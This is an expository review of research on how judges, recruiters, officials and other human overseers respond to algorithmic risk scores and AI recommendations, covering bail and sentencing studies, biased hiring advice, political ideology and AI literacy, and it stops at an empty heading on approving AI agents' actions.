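A recommendation adds a threshold to a risk score. Most courts introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which one judges respond to. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) isolates the effect of the recommendation by studying Kentucky, which introduced scores first. Court officers gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money for release when the risk was low or moderate. Albright calls bail without that requirement "lenient bail". A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

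The recommendation for lenient bail covered 90% of cases, but judges had been granting it in only 32%. The legislature set the threshold at a score of 14, when a threshold of 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice. The formula for predicting misconduct did not change, so the new policy amounted to a much more lenient threshold than the judges' own.

Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants then rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. This comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored.

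Albright therefore compared defendants whose scores fell just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the reform, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Before the reform, the gap was 6.5 points, because judges heard a different label for each group and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a past felony conviction. The recommendation itself can account for at most the remaining 6.2 points.

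Some of that effect might still come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The risk level made a difference of 7.9 points there before the reform and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Judges had granted lenient bail to about 16% of people just above the line, so for borderline defendants the recommendation raised that share by 30 to 40%.

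A second test used people charged with minor offences who had none of the risk factors. A judge needs little help from an algorithm to see that these people are low-risk, but the share who received lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal organisation, reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose only from 63% to 67%, although full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Some of those who no longer had to pay would probably have found the money anyway. Judges also still required money from many people for whom the law recommended against it.

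### Unequal responses to the same recommendation

Kentucky's judges responded differently to the recommendation, and this affected racial disparities in bail. An earlier version of the paper, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), reports that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but 9.4 points for Black defendants. The two groups had received lenient bail at nearly the same rate before the reform. Afterward, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive it. The gap would have been 3.3 points if judges had followed every recommendation, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

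The totals overstate how much individual judges followed the advice for white defendants but ignored it for Black ones. Most of the racial difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants changed their practice less for everyone. When Albright let the response to the reform vary by judge, three quarters of the difference disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant. For each additional 10 points in the Black share of a judge's caseload, the judge's response was about 4 points weaker.

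Why they responded less is unclear. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect less political protection from a recommendation. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether a county is rural, so something else about city courts could be responsible. The rule treated equal scores equally, but it produced a racial gap because the judges applying it had different habits and different defendants.

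*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies risk scores that Virginia introduced for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of non-violent felonies out of jail and prison. The scores influenced judges. People who just qualified for a recommendation of an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges still sent more than half of the people with such a recommendation to jail or prison.

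Judges were unusually lenient with young defendants given their scores. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so the algorithm rated defendants under 23 as high-risk. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had fully followed the tool, young defendants' chance of custody would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their relative sentence length by 53%. The actual increases were 4 percentage points and 12%.

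An evaluator who looked only at reoffending would count much of this leniency as error. A judge might reply that sentencing, unlike bail, is partly about what a person deserves. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), describes the departures from the algorithm as systematic and suggests that the judges had other objectives. Because the judges shared this leniency, only comparison with the algorithm revealed it.

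The non-violent tool changed who went to prison but not how many people did, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In their 2019 paper, Stevenson and Doleac interpret this as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. The decline is hard to reconcile with the worry that judges come to follow scores automatically. It also suggests that a reliance weight measured in a tool's first year could be too high for its fifth.

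### Whether advice protects judges from blame

Albright attributes the Kentucky results to the protection that a recommendation gives the judge. Nobody can ever prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved well, but if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake may be in the newspapers. A judge who cares about reputation will therefore lean towards detention. When the legislature has recommended release, it takes some of the blame for a bad outcome, so leniency is less risky for the judge's reputation.

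In the threshold model, this lowers the weight given to a missed harm. If a recommendation halved that weight for the severe overseer in the detention example, the threshold would rise from 21% to about 34%, even though the overseer's views on crime and liberty stayed the same. Some apparent severity would then be fear of blame, which a court could reduce without replacing judges.

Judges' own accounts give some support to this. Many of the judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have. Virginia designed its separate tool for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for high-risk people. The tool never recommended shorter sentences, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient.

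Survey experiments by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested the other half of the argument, that the public blames a judge less for following an algorithm, and found no reduction in blame. This weakens the theory but doesn't refute it, because judges respond to the blame they expect and may overestimate how much a recommendation will protect them. An elected judge may also worry less about the average voter than about an opponent's campaign advertisement, which a survey can't easily reproduce.

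Kentucky's results also have other possible explanations. Albright's tests show that the recommendation did more than pass on a prediction, but they can't show why. Judges may have followed it to save a little effort, since an override required a reason. They may also have followed it because it came from the legislature, whose wishes elected judges are used to treating almost as instructions. If that is the explanation, the 30 to 40% increase might not carry over to a recommendation from a private company's software, which would lack the legislature's authority. The evidence that recommendations change decisions is much stronger than the evidence that they do so by reducing blame.

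### Punitiveness as a measured trait

These field studies measure judges' behavior but seldom their traits. A judge who jails many people may be punitive, afraid of criticism or mistaken about the risk, and it is hard to tell which from court records. Angelova and colleagues surveyed 28 of their judges, and the better judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and money. But the researchers asked which facts mattered when setting bail and did not measure how strongly the judges wanted wrongdoers punished.

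Researchers who do measure traits usually study people who are not judges. Two of the traits they measure most often are right-wing authoritarianism, which combines deference to authority with hostility to those who break its rules, and social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others. A study that used descriptions of crimes in six countries found that the two traits predicted sentences inconsistently, although people who score highly on either might be expected to give harsher sentences.

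Older research found a stronger link, largely because it asked vague questions about attitudes. When asked whether courts should be tougher on criminals, one person may picture a murderer and another a shoplifter, so they can disagree even if they would agree on the sentence for each crime. Measures of authoritarianism also include statements in favour of cracking down on troublemakers, so their correlation with general support for harsh punishment comes partly from asking the same question twice. Much of this overlap disappears when everyone sentences the same burglar with the same record. Jury researchers have faced the same problem with their own scales of authoritarianism.

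Punitiveness may still affect sentences. A specific measure, such as the sentences a person proposes for a set of test cases, might predict that person's later decisions much better than a broad scale of political personality. But it would come close to measuring severity itself, so it would be less useful for explaining where the severity comes from.

Even less is known about how such traits affect responses to AI advice. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on judges and AI tools across several disciplines. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that much remains unknown about how responses vary between judges. They point to cognitive style and workload as possible influences. Researchers have linked both to automation bias in other settings.

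Their conclusions are based mainly on American courts and simple tools. Most risk scores in use come from older statistical methods, and the only advanced machine-learning system they found in use advised Pennsylvania's parole board. A judge may well respond differently to a language model that has processed the whole case file and can generate arguments for its recommendation.

A direct test of the role of punitiveness would first measure how punitive each participant is, then give everyone the same cases with AI advice that was randomly harsh or lenient. If more punitive participants followed harsh advice more often and lenient advice less often, that would show an effect on agreement, but not the reason for it. The experiment would also have to ask participants to estimate the risk as well as choose a sentence, to show whether they doubted the AI's risk estimate or simply wanted more punishment.

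## Political views and group preferences

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that came close to the test still missing for punitiveness, because it measured people's preferences first and then randomly assigned them different AI advice. The participants were 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each first stated how much an applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score mattered to them, and which type of applicant they favoured. They then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. About a third decided without AI advice, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that used both, strongly favouring men and,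 to a lesser extent, Germans.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan worth about €4.30, which the experimenters tripled, and could return as much or as little as they liked. Participants who hired earned more if their chosen applicant had done more sums, and those who lent earned more if the borrower had returned more. An unfounded preference could therefore cost them money. The researchers also told participants whether relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

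Participants gave little weight to either AI's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more closely than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever AI it came from.

Even so, the advice changed whom participants chose. Participants who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair AI still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. People who had said they preferred a group chose its members more often, and this link was equally strong with no AI, the fair AI and the discriminatory AI.

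### When people follow the AI closely

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much heavier reliance among 528 Americans recruited online. Participants screened CVs for 16 occupations, half of them well paid and half badly paid. In each scenario they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was plainly unsuitable and served as an attention check. A green tick or a red cross showed whether an AI recommended each candidate, but the researchers had set these recommendations themselves. Some were neutral, some were biased to the degree the researchers had measured in real language models, and some favoured one group every time.

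For the well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI had the more realistic bias in favour of White candidates, participants favoured them 75% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI did. Across the 1,526 scenarios in the analysis, race made little difference to people's choices unless the AI's recommendations differed by race.

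Participants who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to choose three of the other four, so they always chose two people from one group and one from the other. The 90% figure is how often the two were White. A White candidate therefore had about a 95% chance of an interview, and an equally qualified non-White candidate had about a 55% chance. Without the AI, both had about a 75% chance.

Wilson and colleagues also looked for traits that made people more or less open to the AI's bias. They used an implicit association test, which times how quickly a person sorts faces or names together with words such as "competent" or "unskilled". Faster sorting suggests an unconscious link between the group and the words. They also asked people about their explicit beliefs on each group's status and their hiring experience. None of the three measures improved the statistical model of people's choices. In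 one supplementary analysis, the AI's recommendation, alone or in combination with the type of job, accounted for over 90% of what the model could explain, while hiring experience accounted for 0.5%.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The reliance weight, w, explains much of the difference, because only a share of 1 − w of a person's own leaning reaches the final judgement. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, an AI that recommended only White candidates for well-paid jobs raised participants' selection of White candidates from 49% to 90%, about 81% of the way to the AI's 100%. For badly paid jobs, the most biased recommendations moved participants 67% or 74% of the way, depending on which group the AI favoured. If these figures are treated as rough reliance weights, only between a fifth and a third of any personal preference would reach the final judgement. An effect that small would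 be hard to detect, because each person contributed fewer than three usable scenarios on average. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants gave the advice much less weight, so their own preferences could have more influence.

But the formula also predicts that preferences will matter less when people have advice than when they decide alone. Gaudeul and colleagues' lines should have been flatter in the two groups with an AI, but they were not. The weight w may have been too low for the change to show, since a weight of 0.1 would flatten the line by only a tenth. Or people may have added the AI's grade to their own view of an applicant, instead of averaging the two as the formula assumes. A good grade would then help an applicant by the same amount whoever was judging, and a recruiter's preference for Germans would affect the decision as much as before.

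Two opposite effects may also have cancelled each other out. Gaudeul and colleagues worried that even a fair AI could help people discriminate more precisely, because they could take its grade as a neutral starting point and adjust it to suit themselves. The display would have made this easy because it showed a separate grade for each characteristic. Such adjustments would make the line steeper, while reliance on the AI would make it flatter. The parallel lines are consistent with all three explanations.

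Differences in design probably explain why participants relied on the AI so much more in Wilson and colleagues' experiment than in Gaudeul and colleagues'. Wilson and colleagues paid a flat fee and used candidates who were about equally good, so following the AI saved participants effort and did not affect their pay. They told participants only that they wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants had money at stake, were warned about discrimination and chose among applicants who differed in many ways. Many also had years of experience, and in follow-up interviews some said they could judge an applicant's softer qualities better than an AI could. Just before choosing, they had seen a table of their own stated preferences, which may have led them to apply those preferences more consistently than they would at work.

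An employee sorting hundreds of similar CVs under time pressure is more like Wilson and colleagues' participants, while a loan officer whose bonus depends on repayments is more like those in the other experiment. The interviews suggest that an employer can restrain or encourage an overseer's preferences, because interviewees said they put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair.

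### How much the missing trait effects prove

The finding that traits made no difference is much less secure than the finding that the AI did. Wilson and colleagues describe their trait analysis as exploratory. They began with a model that included every trait and removed those that did not improve its fit, which they say can suggest what to study next but cannot test a hypothesis. With another statistical method, both the implicit and explicit scores helped predict choices. In combination with the AI's recommendation and the type of job, explicit beliefs accounted for about 10% of what that model explained and implicit associations for 6%. The recommendation and type of job together accounted for about 30%. This model wrongly predicted a third of choices in data the researchers had held back.

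The measure of explicit beliefs was also poorly suited to detecting prejudice. Five of its eight questions were about how society views a group, and the other three were about the group's jobs, economic success and education. Someone who is angry about racial inequality could get the same score as someone who approves of it. Gaudeul and colleagues asked people directly which applicants they preferred, and those answers did predict choices. The two experiments may have produced different results about traits partly because only one measured what people wanted.

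Wilson and colleagues estimated that about 5% of the variation in choices came from lasting differences between participants or between jobs. That estimate covers only a general lean towards one group, so it would miss a stable pattern such as resisting the AI when it favours White candidates and following it when it favours Black ones.

Among participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them, extreme recommendations that matched common stereotypes changed choices by only about 4 percentage points, while equally extreme recommendations that went against the stereotypes changed them by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar kind of bias more easily. If so, these participants resisted the AI when they noticed its bias but otherwise underestimated its influence on them.

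### Agreeing with the AI and relying on it

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the discriminatory AI more often when its preferences matched their own. This may reflect selective adherence, but agreement can also rise without any change in reliance. Suppose a recruiter who decides alone picks the man from 60% of evenly matched pairs, and the AI's advice shifts that figure by 10 percentage points towards the candidate it recommends. The recruiter then agrees with the AI 70% of the time when it recommends the man and 50% of the time when it recommends the woman, even though its advice has the same influence in both cases.

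The line for the discriminatory AI was not steeper than the others. It should have been steeper if people who preferred men had also given more weight to an AI that favoured men, so the experiment gives little support to selective adherence, although an opposing effect could have hidden it.

Evidence on government decisions is mixed. In *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher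 belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They treated human advice in much the same way, so this selective adherence does not seem to be peculiar to AI.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find the effect when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. They ran it shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had played a part, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. If they are right, selective adherence can weaken when people are alert to it, but nobody knows how long that alertness lasts.

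Serving Dutch police officers did respond selectively in another experiment, *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), which used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. Some of the agreement would have occurred without the AI, for the same reason as in the recruiter example. The difference in trust is harder to explain that way, and suggests that officers judged the system by whether it agreed with them. This habit can protect the public from a faulty recommendation, but a fair AI may then do little to correct an officer's own bias.

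### Political verdicts from an AI

Political ideology might make people on one side more willing to accept AI advice in general, or it might make people on both sides accept the advice that suits their politics. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, examined both possibilities in three experiments with 804 people. Participants read about a reliable AI that checks the decisions of judges or loan managers and flags unusual patterns. Some patterns would trouble a liberal, such as a loan manager being unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples. Others would trouble a conservative, such as a judge ruling against companies in pollution cases more often than other judges do. Participants rated how far they agreed that the judge or manager should be investigated, that they trusted the AI's judgement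 and that the AI was being fair. They also answered a questionnaire about their general attitudes to AI.

The effect of a verdict's content on participants' willingness to act on it varied with their politics. The first experiment measured politics on a scale from 1 (very left-wing) to 7 (very right-wing). Liu and Moore's estimates imply that a participant at about 2 was 0.90 standard deviations more willing to act on a verdict that suited liberals than on one that suited conservatives. For a participant at about 4.6, just right of centre, the gap was 0.28 standard deviations.

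Liu and Moore expected conservatives to be the more partisan side, but the results pointed the other way. However, only about a fifth of participants in that experiment placed themselves to the right of the midpoint, so it reveals little about firm conservatives. The stories may also have differed in how serious they seemed. Even someone on the right may think that turning away same-sex couples deserves an investigation more than ruling against polluters does.

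In the third experiment, Liu and Moore asked directly about LGBTQ+ rights and environmental protection, and made the proposed action more severe, suspending the judge or loan manager during an investigation. People who saw more benefits in AI trusted its verdict more and thought it fairer, but they were not clearly more willing to suspend anyone. Willingness to suspend depended much more on whether the verdict suited people's views on the issue. An overseer's decision to approve is closer to this willingness to act than to a rating of trust, so a survey that asks overseers only how much they trust AI may miss much of the effect of their politics.

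Liu and Moore point out that people aren't necessarily irrational when they more readily accept a verdict that fits their views. A person who believes that banks often turn away same-sex couples has a reason to find an alert about this credible. Another person with the same values who thinks the practice is less common might want more evidence before suspending anyone.

### Whether one side trusts AI more

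Liu and Moore's three experiments provide little evidence that political ideology reflects a general attitude to AI. The correlation between conservatism and seeing benefits in AI ranged from −0.07 to −0.13, so conservatism accounted for less than 2% of the variation in those views.

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two experiments in which German citizens' general attitudes to AI strongly affected how they reasoned about its use in municipal services, self-driving cars and the prediction of reoffending. An overseer who dislikes AI may well discount good evidence that a tool works. But if the weak correlations in Liu and Moore's samples hold elsewhere, an employer could not identify such an overseer by asking how they vote.

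People may also judge an AI politically before it has recommended anything, based on what they expect it to change. Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, found that liberals were more willing to accept AI in policy-making, and thought it more impartial, when the existing policy was conservative. Conservatives responded the same way when the existing policy was liberal. In both this study and Liu and Moore's, people favoured the AI when its influence seemed likely to help their side, though here that meant welcoming it where current policy went against them.

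The effect that Cornil and colleagues found did not extend to other kinds of policy adviser. *Ad Machina*, a study of Americans' willingness to hand government decisions to AI, offers a possible reason. It suggests that people in a polarised country may see AI as less partisan than politicians. Support for an AI adviser could then shift from one political side to the other after an election, even if the software stayed the same.

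The strongest evidence for a general difference between conservatives and liberals comes from consumer products. In six studies with 1,548 people, Paul, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) found in *Swipe right* that conservatives were more likely than liberals to accept AI recommendations in areas such as films, music and recipes. They attribute this to conservatives' stronger preference for consistency, since most people assume that such recommendations reflect their past choices. The difference shrank when people realised the AI knew nothing about those choices. Temple University's *New study examines users’ preferences for AI-generated recommendations* (2026) adds that conservatives were less likely to accept recommendations presented as surprising.

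The researchers also ran a Facebook advertisement for a music app that promised recommendations based on the user's past. According to Temple University, 0.33% of views in conservative counties led to a click, compared with 0.13% in liberal ones. The advertisement had 20,902 views, so it must have received fewer than 70 clicks. The comparison is also between counties, which differ in age, income and many other ways besides politics.

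Even if the consumer effect is real, there is little reason to expect it in a courtroom. A risk score reflects the defendant's history, not the judge's past choices, so a judge who values consistency has no special reason to follow it. The effect might be more likely at a bank that trained an AI on its loan officers' decisions and told the officers so.

Other studies have found liberals more receptive to AI. Cui and van Esch report in *Autonomy and control* that liberals preferred shops with AI-enabled checkouts to those with self-service kiosks, while conservatives had no preference. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a study in which AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the news source's reputation. If ideology produced a general attitude to AI,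 the same side should be more receptive in most settings, but these results do not show that.

Overseers may respond to who built an AI system as well as to what it recommends. *Artificial (Partisan) Intelligence?*, a seminar paper, reports that people were less likely to use an AI when they thought its developers' politics differed from their own. Neither trust nor beliefs about the system's accuracy explained this, so the researchers attribute it to favouritism towards one's own group. Two overseers with different politics could therefore respond differently to the same advice if they knew who had built the system.

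On balance, the evidence suggests that ideology affects approval mainly through what the AI recommends, what people expect it to change and who they think is behind it. There is much less support for an explanation based on a general liking or distrust of AI. But most of the evidence comes from shoppers and members of the public answering questions about imaginary cases. Research on real political decision-makers, such as lay judges nominated by Swedish parties, measures actual verdicts but not responses to AI advice.

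This makes political influence easy to overlook in an organisation's records. Suppose two judges each override 20% of an AI's recommendations, one mostly when it recommends jail for drug offences and the other mostly when it recommends release for them. Their override rates are the same, but one could jail a drug defendant whom the other would release. To detect this, a court would have to compare overrides by type of case and by whether the AI recommended jail or release. If its judges followed the AI as closely as Wilson and colleagues' participants did, there would be few overrides to compare, and the choices of the system's designers would matter more than the judges' politics.

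## Knowledge of AI and trust in it

Politics seems to affect approval mostly through what the AI recommends. An overseer's knowledge of AI could affect how they treat its advice whatever it recommends, but the direction is hard to predict. In the formula for the reliance weight, w = r/(1 + r), r is how precise a person thinks the advice is compared with their own view. Learning that language models sometimes invent references should lower r, while using one every day without noticing a problem should raise it. An overseer who thinks the AI's advice is as precise as their own view gives it a weight of one half. The weight rises to two thirds if they come to think the advice is twice as precise as their own view, and falls to one third if they come to think it is half as precise.

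Knowledge of AI may also help overseers tell good advice from bad. A study that reports only how often people follow advice would not show this.

### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. They preregistered the prediction that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as was warranted. They expected overreliance in the middle group because a little knowledge tends to increase confidence faster than understanding, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect.

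Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten real rounds, each with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training, and decided at random whether its recommendation was right.

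Horowitz and Kahn measured reliance by how often people switched answers after seeing advice, and people switched in 23% of rounds. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it should have contradicted the participant in about half of the rounds. If people seldom switched when the advice supported their answer, they must have switched nearly half the time when it disagreed with them.

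The table shows the estimated chance that a person would switch after advice from the AI, by their score on each measure of AI background.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Tested knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern matches the prediction, but the rise is better supported than the fall. The combined index runs from 0 to 1, and the published coefficients imply that the 16% is for a perfect score, although the highest score in the summary data was 0.86. At 0.86, the same curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. A curve of this shape also can't level off, so the evidence for levelling off comes from the raw averages, in which switching peaked near the average score, fell, and then changed little.

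It is also unclear whether the people at the peak relied on the AI too much. Its advice was no better than a coin toss, but participants had no way of knowing that. Many had little reason to trust themselves either. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. For someone who can't tell the aircraft apart, following an adviser with "extensive testing and training" is sensible.

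There is some evidence that knowledge of AI improved people's skill. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly during practice and who switched their answers. The share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from around 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most.

These effects are small compared with everything else that influenced switching: the models that include AI background, education, politics and the difficulty of the round explain only about 1% of the variation. In those models, moving from the far left to the far right of the political scale raised switching by about as much as moving from no AI background to the level at which switching peaked. This analysis covers only advice from the AI, so people on the right may have been more willing to take advice from anyone.

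### Familiarity, knowledge, trust and practice

Horowitz and Kahn's index combines familiarity, experience and knowledge, which could have opposite effects. Familiarity is people's self-reported exposure to AI, such as hearing about it in the news. Experience covers programming and the use of products that people recognise as AI. Knowledge is a score on two quiz questions so hard that only 25 of 9,016 people got both completely right, so Horowitz and Kahn gave it half the weight of each of the others.

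Switching rose most with familiarity, by 10 percentage points, and least with tested knowledge, by 3. People at the top of the knowledge scale also switched less than those at the top of the other scales. Perhaps hearing about AI makes people more willing to follow it, while understanding it makes them more careful, but only 25 people were at the top of the knowledge scale.

General trust in AI differs from knowledge of it, because a person can know a great deal about AI and still dislike it. The researchers measured trust with seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting". They report that more trusting people were more likely to follow the AI, but their regressions seem to show the reverse. In all four models that control for AI background, more favourable attitudes go with slightly less switching, unless higher scores on the scale mean less trust. The averages show more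 clearly that people with above-average trust switched much more often when the AI was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in training. The description made less difference to the others. People may need some trust in AI before they pay attention to evidence about a particular system.

People's reports of their own abilities can also differ from their behavior. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop improved students' use of a language model during a science task but barely changed how they rated their own knowledge and confidence. Those ratings did not predict how carefully the students used the model or how well they did.

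### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets knew much more about AI, and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly.

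The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages appear to include rounds with right advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

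They also report that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds, and interpret this as algorithm aversion. But the advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so these figures would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to accept. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and kept it, because the study treats advice as followed only when someone switches. The number of rounds supports this explanation. If 702 people each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, there should be about 1,560 easier rounds in those four conditions, close to the 1,592 the study counts. The comparison therefore reveals little about whether cadets are less averse to algorithms than other people.

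The cadets did pay more attention to the adviser's quality. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, while the young members of the public switched almost equally often in both cases. The cadets were also more likely to see benefits in AI, but less likely to think it was more accurate than humans.

The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to the academy, so it may have attracted or selected people who were already careful. The cadets were all at one American institution and mostly men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly women. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and chatbots had become common in between.

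Perhaps most importantly, the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets may have understood the instructions better or simply tried harder. The groups still differ in the adjusted comparison, which accounts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of ability.

That comparison also casts doubt on AI knowledge as the explanation. Once Kahn and colleagues accounted for whether someone was a cadet, AI background no longer predicted who would follow wrong advice, and neither did trust in AI. But they modeled the effect of background as a straight line, so they could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the earlier experiment. The academy could find out whether training helps by teaching a randomly chosen half of its cadets about AI, testing everyone, and then teaching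 the rest.

### Why people who know less may want AI more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that in most of its studies, people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. The researchers tested knowledge with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions. Students with lower scores were more willing to let a chatbot help with their written assignments. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people with lower scores were more inclined to prefer an AI to a human for tasks such as designing a business plan or suggesting what to do on a date. Yet when the researchers asked 36 insurance executives whom they would target with new AI products, all of them chose customers who knew more about AI.

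Knowledge accounted for about 10% of the variation in preferences in that American sample, but only about 0.5% in another study, which asked 1,000 people general questions about AI products.

People who knew less about AI were more enthusiastic about it, even though they rated it as less capable than others did and were more afraid of its effects on humanity. They were also more likely to agree that it "seems magical" and to feel awe at it, which Tully and colleagues think explains their enthusiasm. A person who understands how a program can predict whether a joke is funny without having a sense of humour may find the program less impressive.

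If this explanation is right, the link should depend on the task. The researchers asked one group about tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion column, and another group about similar tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. People who knew less about AI were keener on it than people who knew more for the first kind of task, but less keen for the second.

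This may explain part of the apparent conflict with Horowitz and Kahn. Identifying an aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail doesn't seem to need human qualities, so people who know more about AI should be more willing to accept its help, at least up to a point. A bail or sentencing decision involves both kinds of task. A judge who understands AI might accept its estimate of the risk of rearrest more readily than other judges would, but be warier of its recommendation on what punishment someone deserves. Tully and colleagues did not test this on judges or anyone else making decisions about other people.

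These studies also mainly measured preferences and reported use, which can differ from behaviour. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI for 33% of tasks, but people who had access to it used it for 47%. For the easiest tasks, such as adding two numbers, the figures were 20% and 38%. An overseer who says they would rather decide alone may still ask the AI when it is easily available.

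Knowing about AI may even make people worse at judging their own work with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done. Fernandes and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems.

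The effect of such overconfidence on an overseer probably depends on what they are confident about. In the aircraft experiment, people who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Confidence in their unaided judgement seems to make people resist advice. Overseers who are too confident in what they and the AI produce together may instead approve it without checking.

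### Approving an AI agent's actions

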